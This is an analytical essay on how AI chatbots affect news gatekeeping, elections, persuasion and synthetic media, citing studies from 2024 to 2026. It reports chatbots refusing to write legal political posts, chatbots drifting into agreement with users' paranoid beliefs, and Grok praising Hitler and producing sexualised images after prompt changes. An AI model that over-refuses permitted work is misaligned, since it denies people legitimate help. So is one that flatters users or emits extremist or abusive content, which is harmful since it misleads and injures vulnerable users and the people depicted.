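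*On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) reports that in many influence campaigns AI produces material in bulk, but human operators still select, edit and post it. Many more people can now produce content easily, but that doesn't guarantee them an audience, because a few platforms still control distribution through their ranking software.

### Answers instead of visits

When a chatbot answers a question about the news, the reader may never visit the website of the publisher that reported it. The publisher then loses advertising revenue, a possible subscriber and control over how the story is presented.

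Few people so far get their news mainly from AI chatbots. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7 to 10 per cent of people in a year across dozens of countries, but only 1 per cent called AI their main source. Weekly use was 17 per cent in the youngest age group and 5 per cent in the oldest. Press Gazette notes that it was not rising in Britain or the United States. These figures cover chatbots such as ChatGPT and don't count everyone who reads an AI summary above ordinary search results, which six in ten American adults now do.

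Social media has displaced publishers much more than chatbots have. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 54 per cent of people used social media and video networks for news, 52 per cent used television and 51 per cent used news organisations' own websites and apps. This was the first time social media had overtaken publishers' own sites. Including chatbots with social media raised the total only to 56 per cent, so most people who get news from chatbots also get it from social media.

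Of the people who used chatbots for news, 42 per cent asked follow-up questions, 35 per cent got the latest news and 33 per cent asked whether a source was reliable. Deciding which outlets to trust is part of a gatekeeper's job, and the last group had handed it to chatbots.

The evidence on lost visits is less clear. In the countries where the Reuters Institute asked, only 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 per cent from search engines and 17 per cent from social media. Most of that gap exists because only 9 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news at all. Close to half of those users therefore said they regularly clicked through. People may overstate how often they check a source, and someone who clicks often may still click less than before.

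Google limits some of the damage by turning off its AI summaries for some searches about breaking news and showing publishers' stories instead, but it made that rule itself and can change it.

### Who decides what Grok says?

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has given the public its best view of an owner adjusting a model. It answers questions in public on X, the social network Musk owns, so users notice when its behaviour changes. Several changes in 2025 drew attention:

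- In February, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line.
- In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and started publishing its prompts.
- In July, after Musk had complained that Grok parroted the established media, xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days it was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update, live for about 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users.
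- Later that month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a contested question. xAI changed its instructions again.

A few lines of text that most users never saw had changed the answers a large audience received. A newspaper owner couldn't rewrite every page so quickly without the staff noticing. But xAI evidently didn't intend to produce a chatbot that praised Hitler. In a *New York Times* column that week, Tufekci (2025) described language models as "plausibility engines" that learn from vile material as well as great literature. On that view, a small change in instructions can bring out responses that nobody at the company wrote or wanted. The July episode therefore supports two of the fears about control, because the owner had great power over the model and couldn't fully predict the result.

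Musk has also failed to make Grok's answers match his views. In January 2026 an American immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, and Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. When a user asked Grok about the video of the shooting, it answered that she had not. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews found that rival chatbots gave similar answers, and thinks this is because companies train their models on much the same text.

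An owner can get around this by restricting a chatbot's sources. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, has an answer engine that uses technology from the AI company Perplexity. *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes an informal test in which DiResta spent a few hours asking it questions. Almost all the citations came from four right-leaning outlets, including Fox News and The Epoch Times. The test shows that an owner can slant a chatbot without retraining the model.

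Grok's answers matter more because so many people on X use it to check facts. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counts almost 1.7 million fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Indicator reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the bot in its first six months there.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) compared Grok with Community Notes, a system in which X users write corrections and vote on which ones to display. In a sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026, notes appeared on only 3.3 per cent of the posts people had asked about, and Grok gave about thirty answers for each post with a note. The comparison favours Grok because the sample included only posts on which someone had already called it. Even so, a company's model did far more visible checking on those posts than users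 did.

Only 30 per cent of Grok's answers named or linked to a source. Another 60 per cent mentioned unspecified reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Readers usually couldn't tell from the answer which reporter had established a fact.

### The test of 268 prompts

Companies also influence what people can say with a chatbot's help. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that Jacob Mchangama directs, gave 268 prompts to several popular chatbots. Some asked for a Facebook post arguing for or against transgender women's participation in women's sports or the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. In Big Think's *Even AI is self-censoring. Here's why that matters*, Mchangama says the chatbots often refused, although the posts would have been legal in the United States and not hate speech under stricter European standards.

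When his team repeated the test a year later, most models refused less often. The exceptions were Chinese models such as DeepSeek, especially on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government.

The test measured whether chatbots would write one-sided posts, not whether they would explain both sides to someone who asked. A person whose request is refused can still write the post themselves. But the results show that a handful of companies set limits on legal speech and moved them within a year, without any vote or change in the law.

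Even Mchangama, a leading critic of elite panic, is alarmed about this form of control. In 2024 he and White warned that safeguards against harmful AI content could be used to hide information and enforce conformity. Mchangama wants open models that anyone can modify, so that no company can block the flow of information. Some evidence supports this remedy. In February 2025 Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government would rather avoid.

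### Governments

A government that wants to influence newspapers has to deal with many editors. If most people get their answers from four or five chatbots, it can pressure four or five companies instead.

China openly requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" under rules issued in 2023, which helps to explain why DeepSeek refuses some political questions. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts after it generated insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The Trump administration's order on "ideological neutrality" is milder, since it covers only the models federal agencies buy. But a company that wants government contracts may prefer to adjust its main model rather than maintain a separate one for officials.

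Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) describes the worst case, in which an authoritarian government makes all the major chatbots in a country confirm its version of events. Censors can already remove books and articles, but a chatbot could also argue the government's case with each citizen who had doubts.

### Swarms of artificial people

Readers also judge a claim by how many other people seem to believe it, and AI can fake that too. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026, describe groups of AI agents that pose as people on social media. They define a malicious swarm as one whose agents:

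- keep the same identities and memories over time;
- pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content;
- adapt to people's reactions as they happen;
- need little human supervision;
- can work on several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts were expensive to run well and easy to spot. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to post on Twitter during the 2016 American election. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Its accounts also tended to repeat themselves, and platforms look for accounts that behave too much alike. In an AI swarm, each account could have its own slang and posting hours, join a local parents' group and spend months making friends before mentioning politics.

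Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. A crowd's average guess is often better than an expert's, but only if people make their errors independently. Statisticians can express the loss in a formula. If n people make errors of similar size, and the average correlation between any two people's errors is r, then

number of independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When 100 people's estimates have a correlation of 0.1, their average is only as reliable as that of about nine independent people. If one operator controls all 100 accounts, readers get only that operator's view, though it appears to come from 100 people.

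Swarms could also influence what chatbots say. The pro-Russian "Pravda" network publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues think the articles are meant mainly to be collected as training data for AI models. If so, the network's operators are trying to reach people through chatbots' answers rather than through the websites.

Research cited in *TeleTwin* (2026) has documented networks of fake accounts run by language models, but the complete swarm is still mostly a forecast. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about the risks in Africa, still called it a "plausible scenario". Campaigns in which people select and edit the posts don't qualify, because a swarm must run with little human supervision. Schroeder and colleagues themselves describe the harms as conditional, because much depends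 on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

If swarms spread, control would shift from platforms and ordinary users to whoever can pay for the agents. Schroeder and colleagues note that domestic politicians are among the most prolific sources of misleading information, so some of the buyers may already be in power.

### Could chatbots give influence back to experts?

The British philosopher Dan Williams argues in a March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, that chatbots will mostly help experts. The essay builds on *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (Williams, 2025), where he argues that social media weakened elite gatekeepers and so revealed popular beliefs that they had kept out of view. In Western democracies these included hostility to foreigners, conspiracy theories and quack medicine, as well as ordinary conservative opinions.

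He thinks chatbots reverse this. He calls them a "technocratising" force because their answers lean heavily towards expert opinion. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* explains why this might happen. Companies train their models to give one safe and helpful reply out of the many they could produce, which favours the mainstream view. Many chatbots also search for documents before answering, and often find scientific journals, official reports and major newspapers.

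Williams argues that AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models accurate. They want to sell expert-level intelligence, and a law firm won't pay for a model that invents cases. Social media companies, by contrast, earn money from attention whether or not a post is true. He also thinks chatbots make better teachers than human experts because they can answer any number of objections without becoming rude or tired.

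Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes a similar argument by John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*. He groups the printing press with TikTok as media that spread power, and suggests that AI, like radio and television, concentrates it. Matthews compares chatbots with American television news in the mid-1960s, when 90 per cent of the sets in use at dinner time were tuned to three networks, which relied on official sources. The networks gave the country a shared but limited picture of events. In 1961 the head of CBS dismissed the reporter Howard K. Smith for supporting civil rights activists on air.

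Grok provides some evidence for Williams. In a sample of 188 posts from the study by Renault and colleagues, cited by Wack and Warren, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. The two rates are close, but the fact-checkers disagreed so often that matching them isn't a very demanding standard. Grok did worse in fast-moving events. DFRLab analysed 130,000 posts, according to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, and found Grok's checks inconsistent during the 2025 war.

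Noah Smith also expects chatbots to moderate opinion, but because he thinks a model reflects something like the average view of everyone who wrote its training data. The average public view can be far from the expert consensus, for instance on nuclear power or immigration, so the chatbot Smith describes would not always give the expert view that Williams expects.

The commercial argument has become weaker since companies began putting ads in chatbots. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in January it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT, after Microsoft, Google and Amazon had added them to their assistants. Ads give a company a reason to keep people talking to its chatbot, even though an ad beside an answer doesn't make the answer false.

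Chatbots are also least reliable as experts during long conversations, when they tend to drift towards agreeing with the user. Vox describes an extreme case in which ChatGPT came to affirm the paranoid beliefs of a man who later killed his mother. Matthews considers this drift the strongest reason to doubt his own theory, though he suspects it affects only a minority of users.

Williams's theory is also limited because chatbots can only correct people who ask them something. They don't help someone who scrolls through a feed of fake videos and never asks about them. The people who use chatbots for news are mostly those who already follow it closely. The Reuters Institute found that 18 per cent of the keenest news consumers used them for news, compared with 7 per cent of those who get news once a day.

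According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it comes mainly from his own use of chatbots. He also accepts that experts are sometimes wrong and that giving everyone the same answer could be dangerous.

### Do gatekeepers have less to fear from AI?

If Williams is right, gatekeepers have less reason to fear AI than they had to fear social media. A public health official whose advice competes with that of TikTok influencers should welcome people asking a chatbot that repeats the official advice. This counts against the elite-anxiety account, which assumes that a new medium lets the public escape the gatekeepers' influence. Even large numbers of fakes might help some gatekeepers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that users who can't tell real people from machines may retreat to famous names, verified accounts and established news outlets.

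But gatekeepers can misjudge their own interests. The officials who warned about deepfakes in 2024 were thinking of fake videos on social media, and they may not have considered what chatbots would do for expert opinion. Even if Williams is right about the effects of AI, these officials may have feared for their authority, but that fear would be less likely to come true.

Experts and publishers also have different interests. A scientist gains influence when a chatbot repeats the findings of a journal article, even if nobody opens the journal, but a newspaper needs people to visit its site. Its reporting can shape the answers that millions of people read while its income falls, and Vox warns that chatbots will have less reliable material to draw on if news organisations can no longer afford to produce it. An editor who fears AI for this reason is worried about losing money and readers to technology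 companies, which is different from fearing what the public will do with unfiltered information.

Technology companies are now gatekeepers too. In *Why Information Refuses to Be Controlled* (Bateman and Wanless, 2025), Alicia Wanless finds it odd to describe technology giants as outsiders breaking an elite's monopoly, given how much control they have. Even if chatbots spread expert opinion, their owners choose which experts to trust and can change that choice without telling anyone.

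## Did the predicted damage from AI-made information arrive?

In 2023 and 2024, countries with nearly half of the world's people held elections, and many observers expected AI to disrupt them. In January 2024, experts including industry leaders and policymakers ranked false information as the top short-term risk, according to Chan in *AI-powered misinformation is the world's biggest short-term threat, Davos report says*. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024) warned that such information could destabilise societies.

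That ranking is hard to check against what happened, because respondents rated how severe a risk was and did not predict specific events. Other forecasts were bolder. Simon and Altay quote one that warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon", and European officials issued warnings that Mchangama calls elite panic. In a large survey of AI researchers that Simon and Altay cite, 86 per cent were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

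### The elections of 2024

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters got phone calls in which an AI copy of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine, and nobody repeated the scheme. Two of the major false stories in the last weeks of the presidential campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, did not depend on AI.

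The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 uses of AI that the magazine *WIRED* had recorded in that year's elections. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a copy of his own voice to read his typed messages aloud, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Four of the remaining cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces.

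Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Many people used "cheap fakes" made without AI, such as slowed-down speeches or scenes with hired actors. In one collection of falsehoods about the 2024 American election, cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI-made content, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

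The count would miss any deepfake that fooled everybody. A few hundred dollars is also a small sum for one video, but ten thousand videos at that price would cost millions of dollars. Still, an undetected fake could hardly have swung a national election without making some claim that reporters would have investigated.

Simon and Altay say the effects were small mainly because it is hard to persuade voters of anything. An analysis of 40 field experiments on American campaigning estimated that campaigning had, on average, zero effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

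They also think the forecasters focused too much on the supply of falsehoods and too little on the demand for them. Most people get their political news from a few sources they trust, and those who read a lot of false news have usually sought it out. The internet already held more of it than anyone could read. Better picture quality adds little because people judge a video largely by who shared it, and a blurry clip from the BBC will convince more people than a flawless one from a stranger. Another common fear was that AI would tailor its messages to each voter. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that such messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

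*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different reason why creators rarely tried to deceive. Influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because this kept their legal and reputational risks low.

Together these explanations fit 2024 well, but much of the research behind them concerns advertisements, which can't respond to a voter's objections. Precautions may also have helped. According to The New Republic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others signed an accord on deceptive election content in February 2024. Google and OpenAI later restricted their chatbots' answers about the American election. Nobody knows how much difference these precautions made.

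Romania comes closest to an exception. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the intelligence services described a covert TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the far-right candidate who had come first. But the campaign relied mainly on coordinated accounts and paid influencers, not deepfakes, and nobody has established how many votes it won.

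### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, warned against treating the outcome of 2024 as a sign of stability. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake video bulletin from the national broadcaster showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She denounced it and won with 63 per cent of the vote. The same video could do far more damage in a close race on the eve of polling, when there is little time to correct it.

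The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a bigger test. A month earlier, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) repeated the forecast of 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, found nearly 300 ads that used AI. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, campaigns and their supporters spent more than $187 million on these ads, up from about $50,000 in 2024.

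More than 90 per cent of that money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released an AI video of his opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon, but Talarico won. In Michigan, Mike Rogers showed Abdul El-Sayed plotting inside a Trojan horse with other Democrats, but El-Sayed won. One Texan voter told the reporter he remembered thinking the advertisements were clearly fake, but could not recall anything in them.

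These defeats are weaker evidence than they seem, because Republicans were facing a landslide that many polls had predicted and might have lost by more without the advertisements. Paxton's earlier primary win, which followed an advertisement showing his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat, is equally weak evidence that such advertisements work. The defeats do rule out an effect large enough to overturn a clear lead.

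AI advertisements may seem absurd partly because of how researchers find them. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its staff identified them through press reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and calls the total an undercount. The total would leave out any advertisement whose AI footage nobody noticed. Of the 164 the project had found by September, 69 per cent carried no disclaimer.

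Foreign governments mostly failed to find an audience. CNA reports that three groups of accounts linked to China drew attention mainly from within their own circles. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger published more than 150,000 posts on X, some of them aimed at Israeli and French voters. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (Swenson, 2026) describes two videos attacking Democratic Senate candidates, copies of which had hundreds of shares after X removed the originals. An Iranian operation did better at getting past editors. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that its operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 articles, some of which legitimate outlets published. Most of the articles were about relations between Iran and the United States, not the midterms.

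On present evidence, public worry about election deepfakes exceeds their measured effect, though some operations may still come to light. In a University of California, San Diego survey, about 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had influenced the midterms.

### What a conversation with AI can do

Experiments on persuasion give more reason for concern. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models. The models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated

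effect = average agreement after a persuasive chat − average agreement in the control group

The average effect was 9.4 points. Many people may have moved a little without crossing the middle of the scale, so this doesn't mean that 9.4 per cent changed sides. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which is one reason studies of advertisements may be a poor guide.

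Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen draft replies would persuade best, and used it to choose the replies of a small model that anyone can download. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, as much as that of a leading commercial model of 2024, so persuasive AI is not limited to the companies with the largest models.

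Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion before real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). About 2,300 Americans talked with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 vote. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, 1,530 and 2,118 people took part before the 2025 elections, and voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate. All these effects were larger than those video advertisements usually have.

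*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people who received good pay and bonuses for success. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
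| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from writing more, and faster. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. AI also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. Out of a £1 bonus, people who had talked with the AI gave Save the Children about 21 pence more than a control group did, while those who had talked with the fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

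Most of the persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 British experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of it remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third lasted that long. In the 2026 study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

### Are persuasive chatbots truthful?

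Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims from the 2025 conversations and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. The most persuasive settings were less accurate. When the researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it became slightly less accurate but no more convincing. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and the *Nature* papers, told Science News, "It’s not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). When a model has to produce many claims, it apparently runs out of good ones. In the *Nature* experiments, models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more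 inaccurate claims in all three countries, so the damage may be uneven even if nobody intends it.

AI can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment that Simon and Altay cite, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the change lasted at least two months. The chatbot did not reduce belief in real conspiracies, such as the CIA's secret drug experiments.

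Simon and Altay took this as an early sign that AI persuades best when the facts support its case. The 2026 study weakens that interpretation, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants could also hardly tell when the other side was making things up. Other researchers have used AI to talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. A chatbot's effect on public knowledge therefore depends largely on the people who build and instruct it.

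### Why elections hardly moved

The experiments and the election studies can both be right, because an experiment starts when somebody has already agreed to talk. A campaign first has to find voters, get their attention and keep it. Participants in the experiments received payment, and those in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. The effect on an electorate is roughly

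average change = share of voters who have the chat × change per chat × share of the change that lasts until polling day

If a campaign got 2 per cent of voters to talk with its chatbot, each chat moved them 10 points, and 40 per cent of that shift lasted, the average voter would move 0.02 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.08 points. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a method that works very well on individuals can have an effect too small to notice in a national result. That effect could still matter in a race decided by a few hundred votes.

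Reaching people may not always be so hard. Participants in the 2025 British experiments could have left after two exchanges and kept their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. Hundreds of millions of people also talk with chatbots every week for their own reasons. If half of all voters used a chatbot that favoured one candidate, a lasting shift of 1 point per user would move the average across all voters by 0.5 points, about six times as much as the campaign in the example.

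Few people seem to use chatbots for election information yet. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that 8 per cent of American adults asked a chatbot for information about the midterms. People asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for voting advice. In one audit, about 92 to 95 per cent of answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate, though scores were lower in Spanish. That is good for most purposes, but a voter who gets a wrong answer may miss the election.

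Chatbots' voting advice is less reliable. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers. In 56 per cent of cases, they put one of the same two parties first, regardless of the views the user described.

### Fraud and sexual images

Election studies don't cover most of the people synthetic media has hurt. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that realistic video matters more in a scam than in politics, because the victim has to believe they are talking to a particular person.

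The total cost of such fraud is uncertain. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2024, a quarter more than the year before, according to the Federal Trade Commission. That figure does not show how many of the criminals used AI, and many victims never report their losses.

The data on sexual deepfakes are better. In a 2023 survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said somebody had made or shared, or threatened to share, fake sexual images of them. The tools have become easier to use since then. In a later American survey by Thorn, a child-protection charity, 6 per cent of people aged 13 to 20 said they had been targets of deepfake nudes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, identified 13 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Better detection may explain some of that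 increase, but hardly all of it.

A single product can also add a great deal of harmful material. Around the start of 2026, users of X discovered that Grok would edit photographs to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so the images varied in severity, but even a much smaller number would be serious harm. Most of the victims were private people with no part in politics.

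### Doubt about genuine evidence

Fakes can also make people doubt what is real. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd at her aeroplane. The Atlantic Council (2024) notes that thousands of people had seen the crowd and that journalists had taken their own pictures. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a dishonest politician gains from such doubt.

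Experiments partly support the idea that politicians can benefit from calling true stories false. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 Americans reports of real political scandals, some followed by the politician's claim that the story was false. The claim won back some support when the report was in writing, but did little when there was video. They collected their data between 2020 and 2022, and video may be less convincing now that it is easier to fake.

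People already doubted true news too much, according to an analysis cited by Simon and Altay of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. Warnings about deepfakes could make that worse. Chatbots don't solve the problem, because most of those that Saifuddin Ahmed, a researcher in Singapore, and his colleagues tested in 2026 could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had made it. Ahmed told CNA that the greater danger was a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot show. That is plausible, but trust in the press and in governments was falling in many countries long before ChatGPT, and nobody has yet separated the effect of AI from the older causes.

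### Which forecasts came true?

The forecast that deepfakes would decide major elections proved wrong in 2024, and nothing found so far suggests that it came true in 2025 or 2026. The expectation that making falsehoods cheaper to produce would automatically lead more people to believe them also held up poorly. Forecasters were right that fakes would become cheap and realistic, and that campaigns and foreign governments would use them. They were also right that AI would become highly persuasive in conversation, although tailoring messages to individuals mattered much less than many had feared. Warnings about fraud and sexual images were the most accurate, but they got less attention in 2024 than warnings about elections.

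The World Economic Forum's claim that false information could destabilise societies remains undecided, partly because nobody said what would count as destabilised. It is also too early to judge AI swarms or the influence of chatbots that people consult every day. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, told KPBS that by 2028 voters would be unable to tell AI advertisements from traditional ones, and that campaigns would use them to target individuals based on their online behaviour. Voters may well become unable to tell the difference, but experiments so far suggest that targeting individuals would make the advertisements only slightly more persuasive.

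## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and all three explanations can account for that. Their predictions differ about who will worry most and what will make the worry rise or fall.

If the concern is a moral panic, we would expect it to depend on alarming stories. People who follow a lot of AI news would worry more than people who follow little, and worry would jump when the press took up the subject, even if nothing new had gone wrong. If it is elite anxiety, we would expect editors, officials and other gatekeepers to worry more than equally educated people who never decided what the public could read, especially if the gatekeepers are losing their audience or authority. If it is justified, we would expect people to worry most about harms that have evidence behind them, and to worry less when the evidence becomes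 more reassuring.

| Test | Moral panic | Elite anxiety | Justified concern | What the answer separates | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who worries most? | Heavy followers of alarming news | Gatekeepers | People the harm has reached, and people who know the evidence | All three | Young adults worry a lot; few figures on gatekeepers |
| What does worry follow? | Press coverage | Gatekeepers' loss of standing | Actual incidents | All three | Mixed on coverage; little on the rest |
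| Is it specific or vague? | Vague, or fixed on untypical stories | Specific: people will believe falsehoods | Specific: harms with good evidence | Only panic from justified concern | Many people name concrete harms |
| Does it change with the evidence? | It rises easily and seldom falls | Not much | It rises and falls | Only justified concern from the other two | It rises; few have tested whether it falls |
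| Which remedies do people want? | Sweeping bans of any kind | Limits on speech | Limits on what AI systems can do | Only elite anxiety from justified concern | Many want both |
| Does it fade with familiarity? | Yes | Not among gatekeepers | Only if the harm shrinks | Only panic from justified concern | Not by mid-2026 |

The most useful questions are who worries about AI and what their worry follows, because the answers could distinguish all three explanations, but the data on these questions are some of the thinnest.

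The other tests are easier to misread. Few victims of sexual deepfakes are gatekeepers, but they want the pictures taken down, which would limit what people may post. Panics can also be specific, as the fear of Mods and Rockers was.

Whether public worry fades as a technology becomes familiar doesn't show whether the worry was justified. Orben found that people moved on from earlier technologies without settling whether the fears were right. Worry about genetically modified (GM) food, by contrast, has lasted. *The state of the ‘GMO’ debate* reports that major scientific academies consider it as safe as other food, yet the public has been sceptical since it went on sale in 1994. In a 2016 survey, more than 60 per cent of Poles opposed its production and sale. So worry about AI isn't justified just because it has persisted while chatbots were becoming commonplace. TechSpot (2026) notes that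 the share of Americans who were more excited than concerned about AI fell from 18 to 9 per cent between 2021 and 2026.

People can also be right by luck. Someone who learned about AI fraud from a lurid television report may still worry about it in proportion to the danger. Researchers who test where worry comes from therefore also have to measure the harm separately.

### Does worry follow press coverage?

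*Dream machine (2026)*, a paper on AI and the creative industries, states the press explanation most bluntly. It calls the public panic "largely manufactured" by news organisations that profit from sensational stories, but doesn't test the claim. Even careful researchers sometimes assume a close link between press coverage and public opinion, as Fast and Horvitz did in using *New York Times* articles as a stand-in for public opinion.

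The most cited study on this question, *Worlds apart?* (Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues, 1999), is about biotechnology. It compared surveys from 1996 and 1997 with press coverage from 1984 to 1996 to find out why GM food troubled Europeans more than Americans. The Irish Times' *Americans are `more positive' about GM foods than Europeans* reports that European newspapers had carried more stories about food biotechnology than the *Washington Post*, but that their stories were generally more positive, even while European readers were turning against the food. Gaskell's team thought the number of headlines had probably made people suspicious, whatever the stories said.

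A column on TechCentral.ie, which predicts that people will look back on a "Great AI Panic", overstates this finding. It says Gaskell showed that the volume of coverage predicted public fear and the actual risk did not. But Europe and America differed in many other ways. Europeans had just been through the scandal over beef infected with BSE ("mad cow disease"), trusted their regulators less and cared more about farmland as countryside. A comparison of two places can't show which of these differences affected public fear. The distrust of regulators may also have been reasonable after BSE.

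In the early 1980s, Allan Mazur, the sociologist who later checked 31 old health warnings, proposed a general version of the idea, that a rise in the amount of coverage tends to turn the public against a technology. His evidence on public reaction was indirect, such as the size of demonstrations and the number of threatening letters. Gutteling (2005), in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media*, tested Mazur's claim with data on both press coverage and public reactions from an international biotechnology project, and the data did not support it.

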